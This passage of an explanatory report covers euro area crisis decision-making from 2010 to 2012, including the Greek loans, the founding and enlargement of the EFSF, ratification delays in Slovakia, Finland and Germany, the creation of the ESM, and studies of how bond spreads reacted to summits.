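That hope lasted less than two weeks. On 15 April Greece asked to open talks on a loan programme. On 22 April Eurostat published a new Greek deficit figure of 13.6%, and Greece's ten-year bond yield averaged 7.8% in April. On 23 April Papandreou formally requested the loans and announced the request from the island of Kastelorizo. The Eurogroup's president, the Commission and the ECB took note of the request the same day and repeated that the euro area governments would decide.

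### €110 billion for three years

The finance ministers decided nine days later, on Sunday 2 May. The Eurogroup (2010) announced that they had agreed unanimously to lend €80 billion over three years, alongside €30 billion from the IMF. The euro area's contribution for the first year was €30 billion, the same as in April. The total had risen to €110 billion mainly because it now covered the second and third years, so the increase is a poor measure of what waiting had cost.

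In return, Greece agreed to cut its deficit to 2.6% of output by 2014, partly by raising taxes. Germany promised the largest loan, €22.3 billion, and Malta the smallest, €75 million. Verwey recalled that the lenders especially feared losses at banks in other countries that held Greek debt. A year later, the rating agency Moody's put EU banks' holdings of Greek government bonds at around €95 billion.

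Several parliaments had to approve the loans before the euro area governments could pay them out, and this time they had a fixed deadline. The governments paid €14.5 billion on 18 May, on top of €5.5 billion from the IMF. They lent €52.9 billion under this first programme, according to the European Stability Mechanism's *How ESM helps Europe*. Greece's second rescue came from the EFSF.

### Fifty hours until Tokyo opened

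Commissioner Olli Rehn recalled in the European Stability Mechanism's *The €750 billion weekend* that the Greek package calmed investors for only a few days. Banks almost stopped lending to one another. When the euro area's leaders met in Brussels on Friday 7 May, ECB President Jean-Claude Trichet warned them that several countries were in danger. He thought Ireland and Portugal were very close to losing access to the markets.

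The leaders resisted at first. Towards midnight they agreed that the Commission would propose a "European stabilization mechanism" and that finance ministers would decide on it on Sunday. Their statement did not specify its size or legal form (Heads of State or Government of the Euro Area, 2010). The Tokyo and Sydney stock markets would open on Monday at 2 a.m. Brussels time, about 50 hours after the agreement, and the governments feared that prices would collapse if they had nothing to announce by then.

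Rehn's staff had to draft a proposal without knowing what Germany and France would accept. Chancellor Merkel and President Sarkozy had evidently reached some understanding, but Rehn could not find out what it was. Benjamin Angel, a Commission official, wrote the text between 2 and 6 a.m. on Saturday. On Sunday the commissioners debated it for longer than planned, while the ministers waited for a document none of them had seen.

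The ministers accepted the €60 billion of EU borrowing but could not agree on the rest, because Germany would not guarantee money the Commission borrowed. Schäuble's deputy, Jörg Asmussen, stalled until de Maizière, the interior minister, could get to Brussels. The US president pressed Merkel and Sarkozy that night. Lagarde, watching for the markets to open in Sydney and Tokyo, asked her colleagues to stay for at least another half hour.

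Verwey learned from Asmussen that Germany could accept guarantees as long as the Commission did not control the money. After midnight, he came up with the idea of a company owned by the governments. The Commission's representatives were reluctant to present it to the Germans, so Verwey did, and he soon returned with de Maizière's agreement.

The governments slightly missed their deadline. John Lipsky, then the IMF's second-in-command, recalled that the announcement came after Asian markets had opened. At about the same time, the ECB, which did not need the governments' consent, announced that it would buy government bonds.

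Chance played a large part in determining the size of the fund. Thomas Wieser, an Austrian official who chaired a committee of senior finance officials, thought €200 billion would be enough. He expected governments to halve whatever he proposed, so he proposed €400 billion, and nobody objected. The ministers then added €40 billion to bring the total, including the €60 billion of EU borrowing, to a round €500 billion.

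Ministers expected the IMF to provide the remaining €250 billion of the announced €750 billion. The Council of the European Union's *Conclusions of the Extraordinary Economic and Financial Affairs Council* (2010) describes the expected IMF share as "at least half as much as the EU contribution". The IMF never publicly committed to a figure. Its head said only that it would help country by country, broadly in proportion to its recent European loans.

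### Guarantees in place of common debt

The Commission had wanted euro area governments to guarantee its borrowing jointly, so that investors could have demanded the whole sum from any one of them. Rehn later acknowledged that this would have created eurobonds "of some sort", meaning common debt of the euro area, which several governments refused to consider. In the EFSF each government guaranteed only a share. A loan would go through five steps, under the agreement published by the Irish Statute Book:

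1. A country asks for help, and the Commission negotiates conditions with it, in liaison with the ECB and the IMF.
2. The guarantor governments vote on the loan and its conditions, and a single vote against blocks it.
3. The EFSF sells bonds to investors, and each government guarantees its share of them.
4. The EFSF lends the proceeds to the country, keeping back a small part as a reserve.
5. Before each further instalment, the Commission reports on whether the country has met its conditions, and the guarantors vote again, also by unanimity.

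Each guarantee covered 120% of the country's share. Germany's share was 27.9%, excluding Greece, which issued no guarantees. If the EFSF sold bonds worth €10 billion, Germany would guarantee about €3.35 billion, whereas under the Commission's plan it could have been liable for all €10 billion. The extra 20% protected investors in case a guarantor could not pay. The other guarantees would still cover the bonds in full if Spain, with a share of 12.2%, could not pay, but not if Italy, with 18.4%, could not. The extra cover also reduced what the fund could lend, because €440 billion of guarantees, less Greece's €12 billion, could back bonds worth at most €356 billion.

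Setting up the fund as a company under Luxembourg law suited governments with different aims. It required no new treaty, and they registered the company on 7 June, four weeks after the agreement. Cautious governments liked that it could not sign new loan agreements after June 2013. Governments with weaker finances preferred guaranteeing the fund's bonds to lending directly to a country in trouble, because they hoped guarantees would add less to their own debt figures.

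Officially, nobody expected to use the fund. Marco Buti, the Commission's senior economic official, says in the ESM's account that the insistence on lending only as a last resort "meant procrastinating until you were staring into the abyss".

### Slovakia stays out

Slovakia's government signed the contract for the Greek loans in May but left the final decision until after the June election (Greek Reporter, *Slovakia rejected to support Greece*, 2010). Prime Minister Robert Fico then lost power to Iveta Radičová, a critic of the rescue. She tried and failed to renegotiate Slovakia's commitments, and her government then agreed to join the EFSF on condition that Slovakia stayed out of the Greek loans.

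On 11 August the Slovak parliament approved the EFSF guarantees but rejected the €816 million loan to Greece by 69 votes to 2, with 13 abstentions. Fico's party did not support the loan its own government had promised, saying it knew too little about Greece's finances.

Ivan Mikloš, Slovakia's new finance minister, told parliament that he did not consider it solidarity for the poor to pay for the rich and the responsible for the irresponsible. The loan would have cost Slovakia 1.3% of its annual output, the highest proportion of any lender, compared with 0.9% for Germany, according to *Slovakia will not contribute to the loan for Greece* (2010), an analysis by OSW, a research institute in Warsaw. But Slovakia's contribution per inhabitant was the lowest, at €151, compared with €272 in Germany. The two measures differ because contributions followed shares in the ECB's capital, which give equal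 weight to population and output.

After Slovakia voted against contributing to the Greek loans, Merkel's spokesman said that "solidarity is no one-way street", according to The Irish Times' *Anger in euro zone as Slovakia votes against Greek bailout role*. But the EU had no formal means of punishing Slovakia. The lending contract, reproduced in the Oireachtas' *Euro Area Loan Facility Act 2010*, bound only lenders that had confirmed completing their national procedures, which Slovakia never did. In September Rehn announced that the other 14 lenders would cover its share, ForexLive reported. They had to do so within the limits they had already promised, so the total available fell slightly. Ireland and Portugal later stopped contributing when they needed loans themselves. Together with Slovakia's refusal, this reduced the €80 billion in planned loans by €2.7 billion.

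If a lender had confirmed but failed to pay on the day, the contract allowed Greece to accept the smaller sum, provided at least 90% of the instalment had arrived. But a single lender could block an instalment entirely by voting against it. In the Oireachtas on 19 May, an Irish deputy asked what would happen if one government voted no although the others thought Greece had kept its promises, and warned that this could create "an enormous sense of crisis". Slovakia kept its money by staying out of the loan, but it also gave up this power to block the other lenders' payments.

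### Eighty days and one weekend

The euro area took 80 days, from 11 February to 2 May, to turn a promise into €80 billion of loans for Greece alone. It then agreed on €500 billion in little more than two days. Of that, the €440 billion from the governments required unanimity, as the Greek loans had, and many of the same ministers took part in both decisions.

When the leaders left the sum open in February and again in March, Greece kept borrowing at higher interest rates, and the others could return to the question a few weeks later. On the night of 9 May, ministers could not wait, because they expected a market collapse within hours that would have hit several of their countries at once. They were also deciding on guarantees, which would cost nothing unless a country used the fund and failed to repay, whereas the Greek loans required billions in cash that month.

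The weekend also looks faster than it was. Many of the EFSF's features came from the work that Verwey's group had done on the Greek loans in March and April. The Council of the European Union's *Decision of the Representatives of the Governments of the Euro Area* (2010) made the governments' €440 billion subject to "their national constitutional requirements", so many of them still had to hold parliamentary votes. Greece received its first loan 16 days after the ministers had agreed to lend, but the EFSF did not yet exist as a company 16 days after the May weekend.

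## Why did agreed changes to the rescue funds take months to take effect?

On 21 July 2011 the euro area's leaders agreed to give new powers to the EFSF, their temporary rescue fund, which they were also enlarging. The changes took effect on 18 October (EFSF, 2011), 89 days later. All 17 members had to complete their national procedures first. By the time the changes took effect, the leaders were working on a further expansion.

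### Why a €440 billion fund needed €780 billion of guarantees

The €440 billion that the governments had guaranteed in 2010 could back at most €356 billion of bonds. On 20 June 2011 the finance ministers finished a contract to raise the guarantees to €780 billion, according to Agence Europe's *European rescue fund* (2011). Each country would cover up to 165% of its share of the bonds, up from 120%. Greece, Ireland and Portugal were borrowing and had stopped issuing guarantees, which left €726 billion. That was enough to back €440 billion of bonds (726 ÷ 1.65), the sum the governments had announced in May 2010.

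The cover had to be this high because investors did not trust all the guarantors equally. Germany, France, the Netherlands, Austria, Finland and Luxembourg then had the highest credit rating. Under the new contract they together guaranteed about €452 billion, so they could have repaid all the bonds even if every other guarantor had failed to pay.

At the July summit the leaders agreed to let the EFSF buy government bonds from investors, offer countries credit as a precaution, and lend to governments that needed to support their banks. They also promised Greece a second rescue, at lower interest and with at least 15 years to repay.

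Ministers then had to redo the contract. They cancelled the version they had signed in July, which not every member had confirmed. Ireland's finance minister signed the new one on 8 September, according to the Irish Statute Book's *European Financial Stability Facility and Euro Area Loan Facility (Amendment) Act 2011* (2011). The parliaments therefore had no signed text to approve for the first 49 of the 89 days.

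### Silence counted as refusal

The EFSF could start work in 2010 once members providing 90% of the guarantees had confirmed, but any change to its founding contract, the EFSF Framework Agreement, required unanimity among those voting.

Under the Irish Statute Book's *Amendment to the EFSF Framework Agreement*, the 2011 changes would take effect only when "all of the Parties" had confirmed in writing that their national procedures were complete. These included Greece, Ireland and Portugal, which would guarantee none of the new bonds. A government that disliked the enlargement could no longer let it through by staying away from the vote. If any member's parliament rejected the bill, postponed it or failed to assemble a majority, the enlargement had to wait. Slovakia provided 1% of the guarantees and Finland 1.8%, but each could hold up the other 16 members just as Germany could with 27%.

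### Germany: a court, then a parliament

On 7 September 2011, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints against the laws behind the first Greek loans and the original EFSF. It rejected the complaints, as observers had expected, but held that the Bundestag must keep control of basic budget decisions and specifically approve every large aid measure. The 2010 law had required the government only to try to reach agreement with the Bundestag's budget committee before giving guarantees. The government would now need the committee's prior approval (Federal Constitutional Court, *Constitutional complaints lodged against aid measures for Greece*, 2011). Breidthardt noted in *German court gives MPs bigger say in euro bailouts* (2011) that this could make it harder to deliver aid quickly.

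The Bundestag approved the enlargement on 29 September by 523 votes to 85, with three abstentions, raising Germany's guarantees from €123 billion to €211 billion. The bill was unlikely to fail because the main opposition parties supported it. It was less certain whether Chancellor Merkel could get an absolute majority of 311 votes from her own coalition, and the German broadcaster DW (2011) reported that she had won its backing. Even so, the Associated Press (2011) described weeks of market turbulence caused by uncertainty about Germany's position.

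The new law also gave the Bundestag a say in how Germany voted in the EFSF. To speed up approval, it let nine members of the 41-member budget committee consent to urgent or confidential decisions on behalf of the whole parliament. The Bundestag elected the nine on 26 October, but the Federal Constitutional Court temporarily suspended their powers the next day at the request of other members of parliament. The judges reasoned that if the nine approved a rescue, Germany would be bound under international law even if the court later found the arrangement unconstitutional. The government could still ask the full Bundestag for approval, as the court explained in its *Temporary injunction regarding the euro rescue package* (2011).

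### Finland's expensive insurance

In Finland's April 2011 election, the True Finns, a party opposed to the rescues, won 19% of the vote. They stayed out of government, but the new coalition under Jyrki Katainen agreed not to support further rescues unless the borrower provided collateral (assets the lender can keep if the loan is not repaid), according to ECFR's *Reinventing Europe*. Katainen threatened to withdraw Finland from the second Greek rescue if it did not get collateral.

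On 16 August Finland announced that Greece had agreed to deposit cash as security for the Finnish loans. EUobserver reported that several other small countries then asked for collateral too. If a country borrows €100 and has to leave €40 of it with the lender, it has in effect borrowed only €60. An Austrian official told The Journal, an Irish news site, that Greece could not afford the deposit and that the other members would pay for Finland's protection.

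The Eurogroup settled the dispute on 3 October by offering collateral to everyone on terms that only Finland would accept. As Agence Europe's *Agreement on unattractive collateral for Finland* (2011) describes the arrangement, it would work as follows:

1. Greek banks hand Greek government bonds to a trustee.
2. The trustee sells them and invests the money in top-rated bonds lasting 15 to 30 years.
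3. If Greece defaults, Finland can claim the collateral, but not before the date on which Greece was due to repay the loan.

In exchange, Finland would give up some of its profit on the EFSF's loans. It would also pay its whole contribution to the permanent rescue fund, the ESM, at once, while the other members paid in five annual instalments. When Jean-Claude Juncker, the Eurogroup's president, asked whether any other country was interested, none was. Michael Noonan, the Irish finance minister, said of the scheme that he "wouldn't dream of trying to explain it", according to The Irish Times' *Finland secures revised deal*.

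According to a Reuters report reposted by Rolfs Griechenlandblog (2012), the collateral covered 40% of Finland's €2.2 billion share of the loans, or about €880 million. Finnish members of parliament could read the contract but not copy it. The finance ministry published the contract only in 2013, after losing a court case, according to Keep Talking Greece (2013). Finland obtained similar collateral for the rescue of Spain's banks in 2012.

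The Finnish government could now tell voters that it had protected them, although most of the loan remained unsecured. Finland's early payment to the ESM was a smaller concession than it first looked, because the other members later sped up their own instalments and finished paying in 2014.

Finland's parliament approved the EFSF's enlargement shortly before the Bundestag did, while the collateral dispute was still open, so Finland did not delay it. Finland could, however, block the second Greek loan, which required a separate unanimous decision.

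### Slovakia votes twice

Slovakia was the last member to vote. Three of the four parties in Prime Minister Iveta Radičová's coalition supported enlarging the fund. The fourth, Freedom and Solidarity, argued that one of the euro area's poorest members should not pay for the debts of richer ones. The average Slovak salary was €780 a month, barely more than the Greek minimum wage of €750. When reporters asked the party's leader, Richard Sulík, about a fall in share prices, he replied that cheaper shares would attract more buyers.

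Radičová tried to make the party support the bill by turning it into a vote of confidence in her government. She could still have won with votes from Smer, the opposition party led by her predecessor, Robert Fico. Smer supported the enlargement but wanted the government to fall first. On 11 October, 55 members of the 150-seat parliament voted for the bill and nine voted against it (Santa and Lopatka, 2011, *Slovak parliament rejects euro rescue fund in first vote*). Another 60 abstained, DW reported. The bill needed 76 votes, and its failure brought down the government.

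The next day, Smer offered to vote for the enlargement in return for an early election. The three parties that had supported the bill agreed to hold one in March 2012, two years early, according to OSW's *Slovakia*. Parliament passed the bill by a large majority on 13 October, 84 days after the summit. Smer's leader, Fico, won the election and returned as prime minister.

In the bargaining models, a player who holds out gets a larger share from the others, but the other 16 members gave Slovakia nothing. Its guarantees rose from about €4.4 billion to €7.7 billion, as the contract had provided. Smer got an election from its domestic rivals. Freedom and Solidarity kept its promise to voters but lost its place in government and failed to stop the fund's enlargement.

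Schneider and Slantchev (2018), in *The Domestic Politics of International Cooperation*, describe Slovakia's refusal to lend to Greece in 2010 as burden-shifting, because the government could save its own money once it knew that the others would rescue Greece anyway. Slovakia could not shift the burden in 2011, because the enlargement could not begin without it.

The failed vote probably had little effect on the timetable, although it attracted attention around the world and European shares fell that day after four days of gains. A week earlier, ministers had expected Slovakia to vote around 14 October, and the bill passed a day before that. The German law authorising the larger guarantees came into force only on 14 October. Even if the governments had kept the 90% threshold of 2010, they could not have started without Germany, which provided 29% of the active guarantees. A lower threshold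 might therefore have saved only a few days.

### Eleven meetings and two unused vehicles

While the parliaments voted, the ECB was buying government bonds, including €22 billion in one week in August. In July, the leaders had agreed to let the EFSF make similar purchases, but it could not do so until every member had ratified the changes. On 3 October, with the Dutch and Slovak votes still to come, Olli Rehn, the European commissioner for the euro, said the enlarged fund would not be enough to stop the crisis from spreading.

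The leaders met 11 times in 2011, at seven meetings of all EU countries and four euro summits, according to the ESM's *Meeting at the opera*. Several of them also talked in October at a ceremony in Frankfurt's old opera house for Jean-Claude Trichet, the retiring ECB president. Trichet reminded them there of what they had promised on 21 July.

Euro area governments now wanted a larger fund without larger guarantees, which would have required another amendment for 17 countries to ratify. France proposed turning the EFSF into a bank that could borrow from the ECB. Opponents replied that this would threaten the ECB's independence and break the treaty's ban on central bank credit to governments.

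On 26 October the leaders chose two other methods, which they thought might multiply the fund's lending power by up to four or five. One was to insure investors against part of their losses on new government bonds. If the EFSF covered the first 20% of losses, for instance, €100 billion could support €500 billion of bonds. The other was an investment fund that would combine money from the EFSF and private investors. Each required a new company in Luxembourg. On Sunday 30 October, EFSF managers in Tokyo, New York and Europe spent the afternoon on a conference call working out how to set them up.

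Estimates of how far the EFSF's resources could be increased soon fell. The fund had already committed part of its money to Ireland and Portugal and set more aside for Greece, and investors seemed to want it to bear more of the risk than the leaders had assumed. Klaus Regling, the fund's chief executive, told finance ministers in November that doubling or tripling its resources was more realistic.

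In December the leaders promised that the two vehicles would be "rapidly deployed". The EFSF declared them ready in February 2012, but it never used them and later dissolved them. Although the plan needed no new guarantees, it took 114 days to prepare, 25 days longer than the enlargement, which required parliamentary votes.

### The permanent fund

The EFSF could not make new loan agreements after June 2013. In October 2010 the leaders agreed that the euro area needed a permanent fund, and that December they settled the text of an amendment to Article 136 of the EU treaty. It stated that euro members could set up such a fund if it was indispensable to the stability of the euro area, with strict conditions for borrowers. The governments wanted the amendment because opponents were already challenging the rescues in the German courts. All 27 governments had to agree to it, and each country then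 had to approve it, according to Parltrack, a website that tracks EU legislation.

In March 2011, euro area governments agreed on the design of the European Stability Mechanism (ESM). It would have €80 billion of its own capital and the right to call on another €620 billion, instead of relying on guarantees. It could lend up to €500 billion and would open in July 2013. Benjamin Angel, the Commission official who had written the May 2010 rescue proposal overnight, had two days to write the first draft of the ESM treaty. According to the ESM, he shut himself in his office with the founding treaties of other international lenders.

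During these talks, Slovakia and other poorer members objected to paying at the same rate as richer countries, so the negotiators temporarily reduced the contributions of new members whose output per person was below 75% of the EU average.

The finance ministers signed the treaty on 11 July 2011. Ten days later the leaders agreed to give the rescue funds new tools, which left the treaty out of date. On 9 December they also agreed to remove most of the wording about making private bondholders share losses, which had frightened investors, to add an emergency voting procedure to bypass the veto, and to bring the permanent fund's opening forward to July 2012. The ministers signed the revised treaty on 2 February 2012.

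The Bundestag approved the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) treaty on 29 June 2012, after Spain and Cyprus had asked for help. Die Linke (2012), a left-wing German party, reported that it challenged the treaty in the Constitutional Court that evening. The treaty could not take effect until Germany ratified it, and Germany's president would not sign the law until the court had ruled. At the time of the hearing on 10 July, one German official told the fund's general counsel that his children had received death threats. A poll in early September found that 54% of Germans hoped the judges would block the ESM.

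The court can take years over a full judgment, but it agreed to give a provisional ruling within about two months. On 12 September it allowed Germany to ratify on condition that the Bundestag approve any increase in Germany's contribution and that the other members acknowledge this limit. Germany completed its ratification on 27 September, 90 days after the Bundestag vote, and the treaty took effect. Estonia, whose supreme court had rejected a similar challenge in July, followed on 3 October, and the ESM opened on 8 October.

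Other countries were late as well as Germany. The leaders had wanted the ESM to open in July, but only nine of the 17 members had ratified by the 10th, according to the ESM. The delay was less dangerous because the EFSF could still lend, and it handled Spain's request until the ESM was ready to take over. At the opening, Rehn pointed out that the ESM had started nine months earlier than first planned, according to the ESM's *Financial milestone*.

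The amendment to Article 136 took much longer. The Czech Republic, which did not use the euro, was the last country to ratify it. The amendment came into force on 1 May 2013, almost seven months after the fund it was meant to authorise had opened. In the Pringle case in November 2012, the Court of Justice had ruled that governments did not have to wait for the amendment before setting up the fund.

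### From agreement to effect

| Decision | Agreed | Took effect | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Greek loans | 2 May 2010 | 18 May 2010 (first payment) | 16 |
| Founding of the EFSF | 10 May 2010 | 7 June 2010 (company registered) | 28 |
| A permanent fund, in principle | 17 December 2010 | 8 October 2012 | 661 |
| EFSF purchases of bonds directly from governments | 11 March 2011 | 18 October 2011 | 221 |
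| Amendment to Article 136 | 25 March 2011 | 1 May 2013 | 768 |
| EFSF guarantees of €780 billion | 20 June 2011 | 18 October 2011 | 120 |
| First ESM treaty | 11 July 2011 | Never | – |
| New tools for the EFSF | 21 July 2011 | 18 October 2011 | 89 |
| Two vehicles to multiply EFSF lending | 26 October 2011 | 17 February 2012 (ready, never used) | 114 |
| Revised ESM treaty | 2 February 2012 | 27 September 2012 | 238 |

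The delays had different causes. The governments did not originally intend to open the ESM before July 2013, so most of its 661-day wait was planned. The guarantee increase would have taken effect sooner if the leaders had not reopened the contract in July to add new tools. Similar changes superseded the first ESM treaty before it took effect.

The Greek loans were the fastest because Greece had bonds to repay on 19 May 2010 and because the other lenders did not have to wait for Ireland and Slovakia. Either country would have delayed the money under the rule that governed the EFSF's enlargement.

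## Did slow decisions spread the crisis in bond markets?

Investors first sold Greek bonds, then Irish and Portuguese ones, and by the summer of 2011 Spanish and Italian ones. Slow decisions may have helped the crisis spread, because a country that might not get help in time has to pay more to borrow, which makes it more likely to need help. But Greece owed more than it could repay, and Ireland and Spain had weak banks, so their bonds would have lost value however quickly governments acted.

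### How doubt raises the cost that justifies it

The table compares what happens to a hypothetical state if investors buy its new bonds at a yield of 4% and at 7%. The state's debt is 120% of its national income, roughly Italy's level in 2011. Each year a sixth of the debt falls due, and the state sells new bonds to repay it. It pays 4% on its old bonds, and its national income grows by 3% a year, including inflation. Amounts in the table are percentages of national income.

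| | New bonds at 4% | New bonds at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Interest bill after one year | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Interest bill after six years | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| Surplus before interest that then keeps debt at 120% | 1.2 | 4.8 |

The surplus in the last row is the debt multiplied by the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate, a standard formula used in Gödl and Kleinert's *Interest rate spreads in the eurozone* (2016). Between 1992 and 2007, Italy's surplus before interest averaged 2.8% of output and Belgium's averaged 4.8%, according to an analysis of Italy's debt on the economics site VoxEU. A state with Italy's record could therefore carry this debt easily at 4%. At 7%, it would need a surplus as large as Belgium's for as long as the yield stayed that high.

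Investors can safely lend at 4% if they expect everyone else to do the same, but would be foolish to accept less than 7% if they expect the others to hold out for it. Either expectation can turn out to be correct, even though the state's finances are the same at the start.

Doubt about a rescue is enough to raise a state's bond yield. Suppose investors want to earn 4% on average, expect to lose 40% of what the state owes them if it defaults, and think there is a 10% chance that it will run short of money in the coming year. If they are sure that other governments would then rescue it, they will lend at 4%. If they think a rescue is only 30% likely, the chance of default is 7%, and they need a yield of about 7% to make up for the expected loss. The extra interest makes a shortage of money more likely. If the chance of a shortage doubles to 20%, the chance of default rises to 14% and the yield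 to about 10%.

A promise of rescue that investors fully believed might therefore never have cost anything. But it would have created moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others will bear part of the loss. The treaty's no-bailout clause was meant to prevent this.

In the table, the interest bill grows by only 0.6% of national income a year. *Euro area sovereign crisis drives global financial markets* (Vause and von Peter, 2011) makes a similar calculation for Italy, whose bonds had an average of seven years left to run. If yields had stayed throughout 2012 at their level of 9 November 2011, one of the worst days of the crisis, Italy's interest bill would have been 0.95% of output higher than at the yields of early 2007. The VoxEU analysis found that Italy could carry its debt even at the yields of December 2011, provided the government balanced its budget from 2014 and the economy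 kept growing, but it assumed that the necessary cuts would not slow growth.

A debt crisis can be self-fulfilling even when it unfolds slowly. Lorenzoni and Werning (2019), in *Slow Moving Debt Crises*, describe how fear of a distant default raises interest rates, which gradually increases the debt until default becomes likely. In their model, this danger disappears if debt is low or if the government reacts strongly enough as debt grows.

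A run can also be sudden. If investors refuse to buy new bonds at a yield the state in the example can afford, it has to find a fifth of its national income within a year. De Grauwe and Ji (2013), in *Self-fulfilling crises in the Eurozone*, compare this to a run on a bank, which cannot call in its long-term loans when all its depositors want their money at once. A government also cannot quickly turn its main asset, the power to tax, into cash. A central bank can stop both kinds of run by promising to provide the money, but in 2010 and 2011 the ECB had made no such promise to governments.

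### From Greece to Italy

The crisis spread before the euro area had lent Greece anything. Arghyrou and Kontonikas (2011), in *The EMU sovereign-debt crisis*, studied monthly bond spreads from January 1999 to February 2010. They found that contagion from Greece, meaning market distress beyond what a country's own finances explain, had already reached most euro area countries, especially Portugal, Ireland and Spain. They attribute Greece's own trouble partly to its worsening economy and partly to a change in investors' beliefs. After November 2009, in their account, investors no longer assumed that Greece would keep the euro or that the other members stood behind its debts.

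Rescue loans did not bring spreads back down. By June 2011 the other members had agreed to lend to Greece, Ireland and Portugal. Yet the Bundesbank (2011) reported that the three countries' spreads had reached records of 1,540, 890 and 810 basis points, although few of these bonds were being traded. On 3 August Portugal's spread was above 900 and Greece's still above 1,200, according to Currency Thoughts' *Ten-Year Sovereign Debt Yields* (2011). The spreads of Spain and Italy, which had suffered much less until then, were both close to 400.

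In *Recent estimates of sovereign risk premia for euro-area countries*, Di Cesare, Grande and colleagues (2012) of the Bank of Italy describe how Italy's spread rose in stages. It was about 85 basis points until April 2010 and averaged about 150 from May 2010 to June 2011. It then climbed to a record of 550 in November 2011, when Italy's ten-year yield reached 7.3%. On 9 November the spread briefly touched 576, after a London clearing house, which guarantees trades between banks, demanded larger deposits from traders of Italian bonds.

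Later that month, investors also began to sell the bonds of countries with sounder finances. French and Austrian spreads approached 200 basis points, and on 23 November even Germany raised only 65% of the money it sought in a bond sale. Ireland had meanwhile begun to recover. Vause and von Peter report that growing exports had brought its yields back to where they were before its rescue in November 2010. In 2012 the pressure moved to Spain, mainly because of its banks. In the second half of July, Spain's spread was up to 120 basis points higher than Italy's.

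A spread can also widen because German yields fall. If Italy's yield stays at 5% while Germany's drops from 3% to 2%, Italy's spread rises from 200 to 300 basis points, although Italy pays no more than before. This effect was large in 2011, when German yields fell by more than a percentage point while investors looked for safe investments, according to Italy's market regulator, Consob. Germany, whose consent mattered most for any rescue, could therefore borrow more cheaply as the crisis got worse.

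### How much the countries' finances explain

De Grauwe and Ji compared spreads with government debt in each quarter from 2000 to late 2011. From 2010 on, Greek, Irish and Portuguese spreads rose far more than the growth of those countries' debts could explain. This did not happen in 14 developed countries with their own currencies, including Britain, Japan and the United States, although many of them also had high and rising debts.

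Di Cesare and colleagues estimated the gap for Italy. In late August 2012, its ten-year spread was almost 450 basis points, but most of their estimates of what it should have been, based on factors such as debt, growth and economic forecasts, were about 200. They think much of the difference came from fear that the euro would break up. Investors were demanding unusually high yields from countries whose new currencies would have lost value in a break-up, and accepting unusually low yields from countries whose currencies would have gained.

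Part of the rise in spreads may have corrected an earlier mistake. Arghyrou and Kontonikas found that before August 2007 investors hardly distinguished between members' finances, and lent to Greece on nearly the same terms as to Germany. Investors may also have expected public finances to get worse in ways that the models did not capture. Even if fear of a break-up caused all of the extra 250 basis points, slow decisions were only one possible reason for that fear. Another was Greek politics, as the parties had trouble forming a government after an election in May 2012.

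### Yields before and after summits

If waiting was what worried investors, yields should have fallen when the governments finally decided. Economists test this with event studies, which compare what a price did around an announcement with what it would probably have done otherwise. A simple event study has four steps:

1. Choose a window, for example the day of the announcement and the four trading days after it.
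2. Work out the normal daily change, for example the average over the 20 trading days before the window.
3. Subtract the normal change from the actual change on each day and add up the results.
4. Check whether the total is larger than the market's usual ups and downs.

Suppose a spread has been rising by 2 basis points a day and then rises by 22 over the five-day window. It would normally have risen by 10, so the study attributes the other 12 to the announcement.

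Smeets (2013), in *EU summit meetings have had little effect on financial markets*, applied the method to summits between autumn 2008 and April 2012, using daily data for seven euro area countries. Only Germany's ten-year yield fell significantly after them. Yields in France, Italy, Spain and Portugal rose significantly over the whole period, so on average the meetings made borrowing more expensive for three of the countries that most needed relief. Smeets suggests that EU summits lack the reputation of a central bank, which announces measures that investors already understand and works towards a known target.

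*Are all euro summits the same?*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, compared bond yields five days before and five days after five summits (May 2010, July and October 2011, and March and June 2012). Typically, yields rose until two or three days before a summit, fell for about five days, then began to rise again. By the fifth day after a summit, they were mostly back to where they had started, and none of the five gave Italy or Spain lasting relief. The June 2012 summit, which agreed to set up a common banking supervisor, did help some governments. German and French yields fell by about a tenth (from 2% to about 1.8%, for example) and stayed down, but the improvement in Spain and Italy lasted only two or three days.

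Relief after the October 2011 summit faded quickly. The leaders agreed to halve Greece's debt to private investors and to multiply the EFSF's lending power, and share prices around the world jumped the next day. Vause and von Peter report that within days investors were doubting how the leaders would carry out the plan, even before Greece's prime minister unexpectedly announced on 31 October that he would hold a referendum. At that point the two vehicles that were supposed to multiply the EFSF's money did not exist.

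Announcements of money for individual countries had no clear effect either. Gödl and Kleinert checked whether the borrower's yield was higher or lower than normal over the nine days around each of 14 announcements of loans or loan instalments. It was higher in eight cases. If higher and lower yields were equally likely, at least eight of the 14 would be higher about 40% of the time, so the result is no evidence of an effect in either direction. They note that 14 cases are very few and that investors may have known in advance that the money was coming.

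Bad economic news did move yields. Gödl and Kleinert tracked five countries around nine European Commission forecasts that were worse than the previous ones, giving 45 cases. Yields rose by more than 0.4 percentage points on average. They were higher than normal in 29 to 36 of the cases, depending on how the economists defined normal. Investors evidently paid attention to whether a country could repay its debts. They may have learned little about that from a loan that everybody expected and that added to those debts.

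The best evidence that decisions helped comes from a Bank of Spain paper, *EMU deepening and sovereign debt spreads* (Kataryniuk, Mora-Bajén and Pérez, 2021). It identifies 91 decisions in the documents of 516 meetings of EU leaders and finance ministers between January 2010 and March 2020. Its main test covered the ones on the euro area's common institutions and budget rules. The day after such a decision, the spreads of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain fell by a little over 4 basis points on average, and they did not rebound over the next two days. The last meeting before each decision, where ministers often announced a provisional deal, had no such effect, which suggests that investors waited for governments to commit themselves.

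Four basis points is small, however, compared with a spread of 400. Spain's spread fell by about half as much as the average, and Italy's did not react. Only 15 of the 39 decisions on institutions and budget rules date from 2010 to 2012, so most of the evidence comes from calmer years. Kataryniuk and colleagues also counted a measure as decided when ministers adopted it, even if parliaments still had to approve it, so their result does not capture the effect of the months spent on ratification.

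Bergman, Hutchison and Hougaard Jensen (2019), in *European policy and markets*, used the price of insurance against default instead of bond yields. At a price of 200 basis points, an investor pays $200,000 a year to insure $10 million of bonds. The paper examines how these prices responded in Portugal, Ireland, Spain and Italy to measures by the ECB, the EU and national governments. Some measures lowered the price, but several had "surprisingly little immediate impact".

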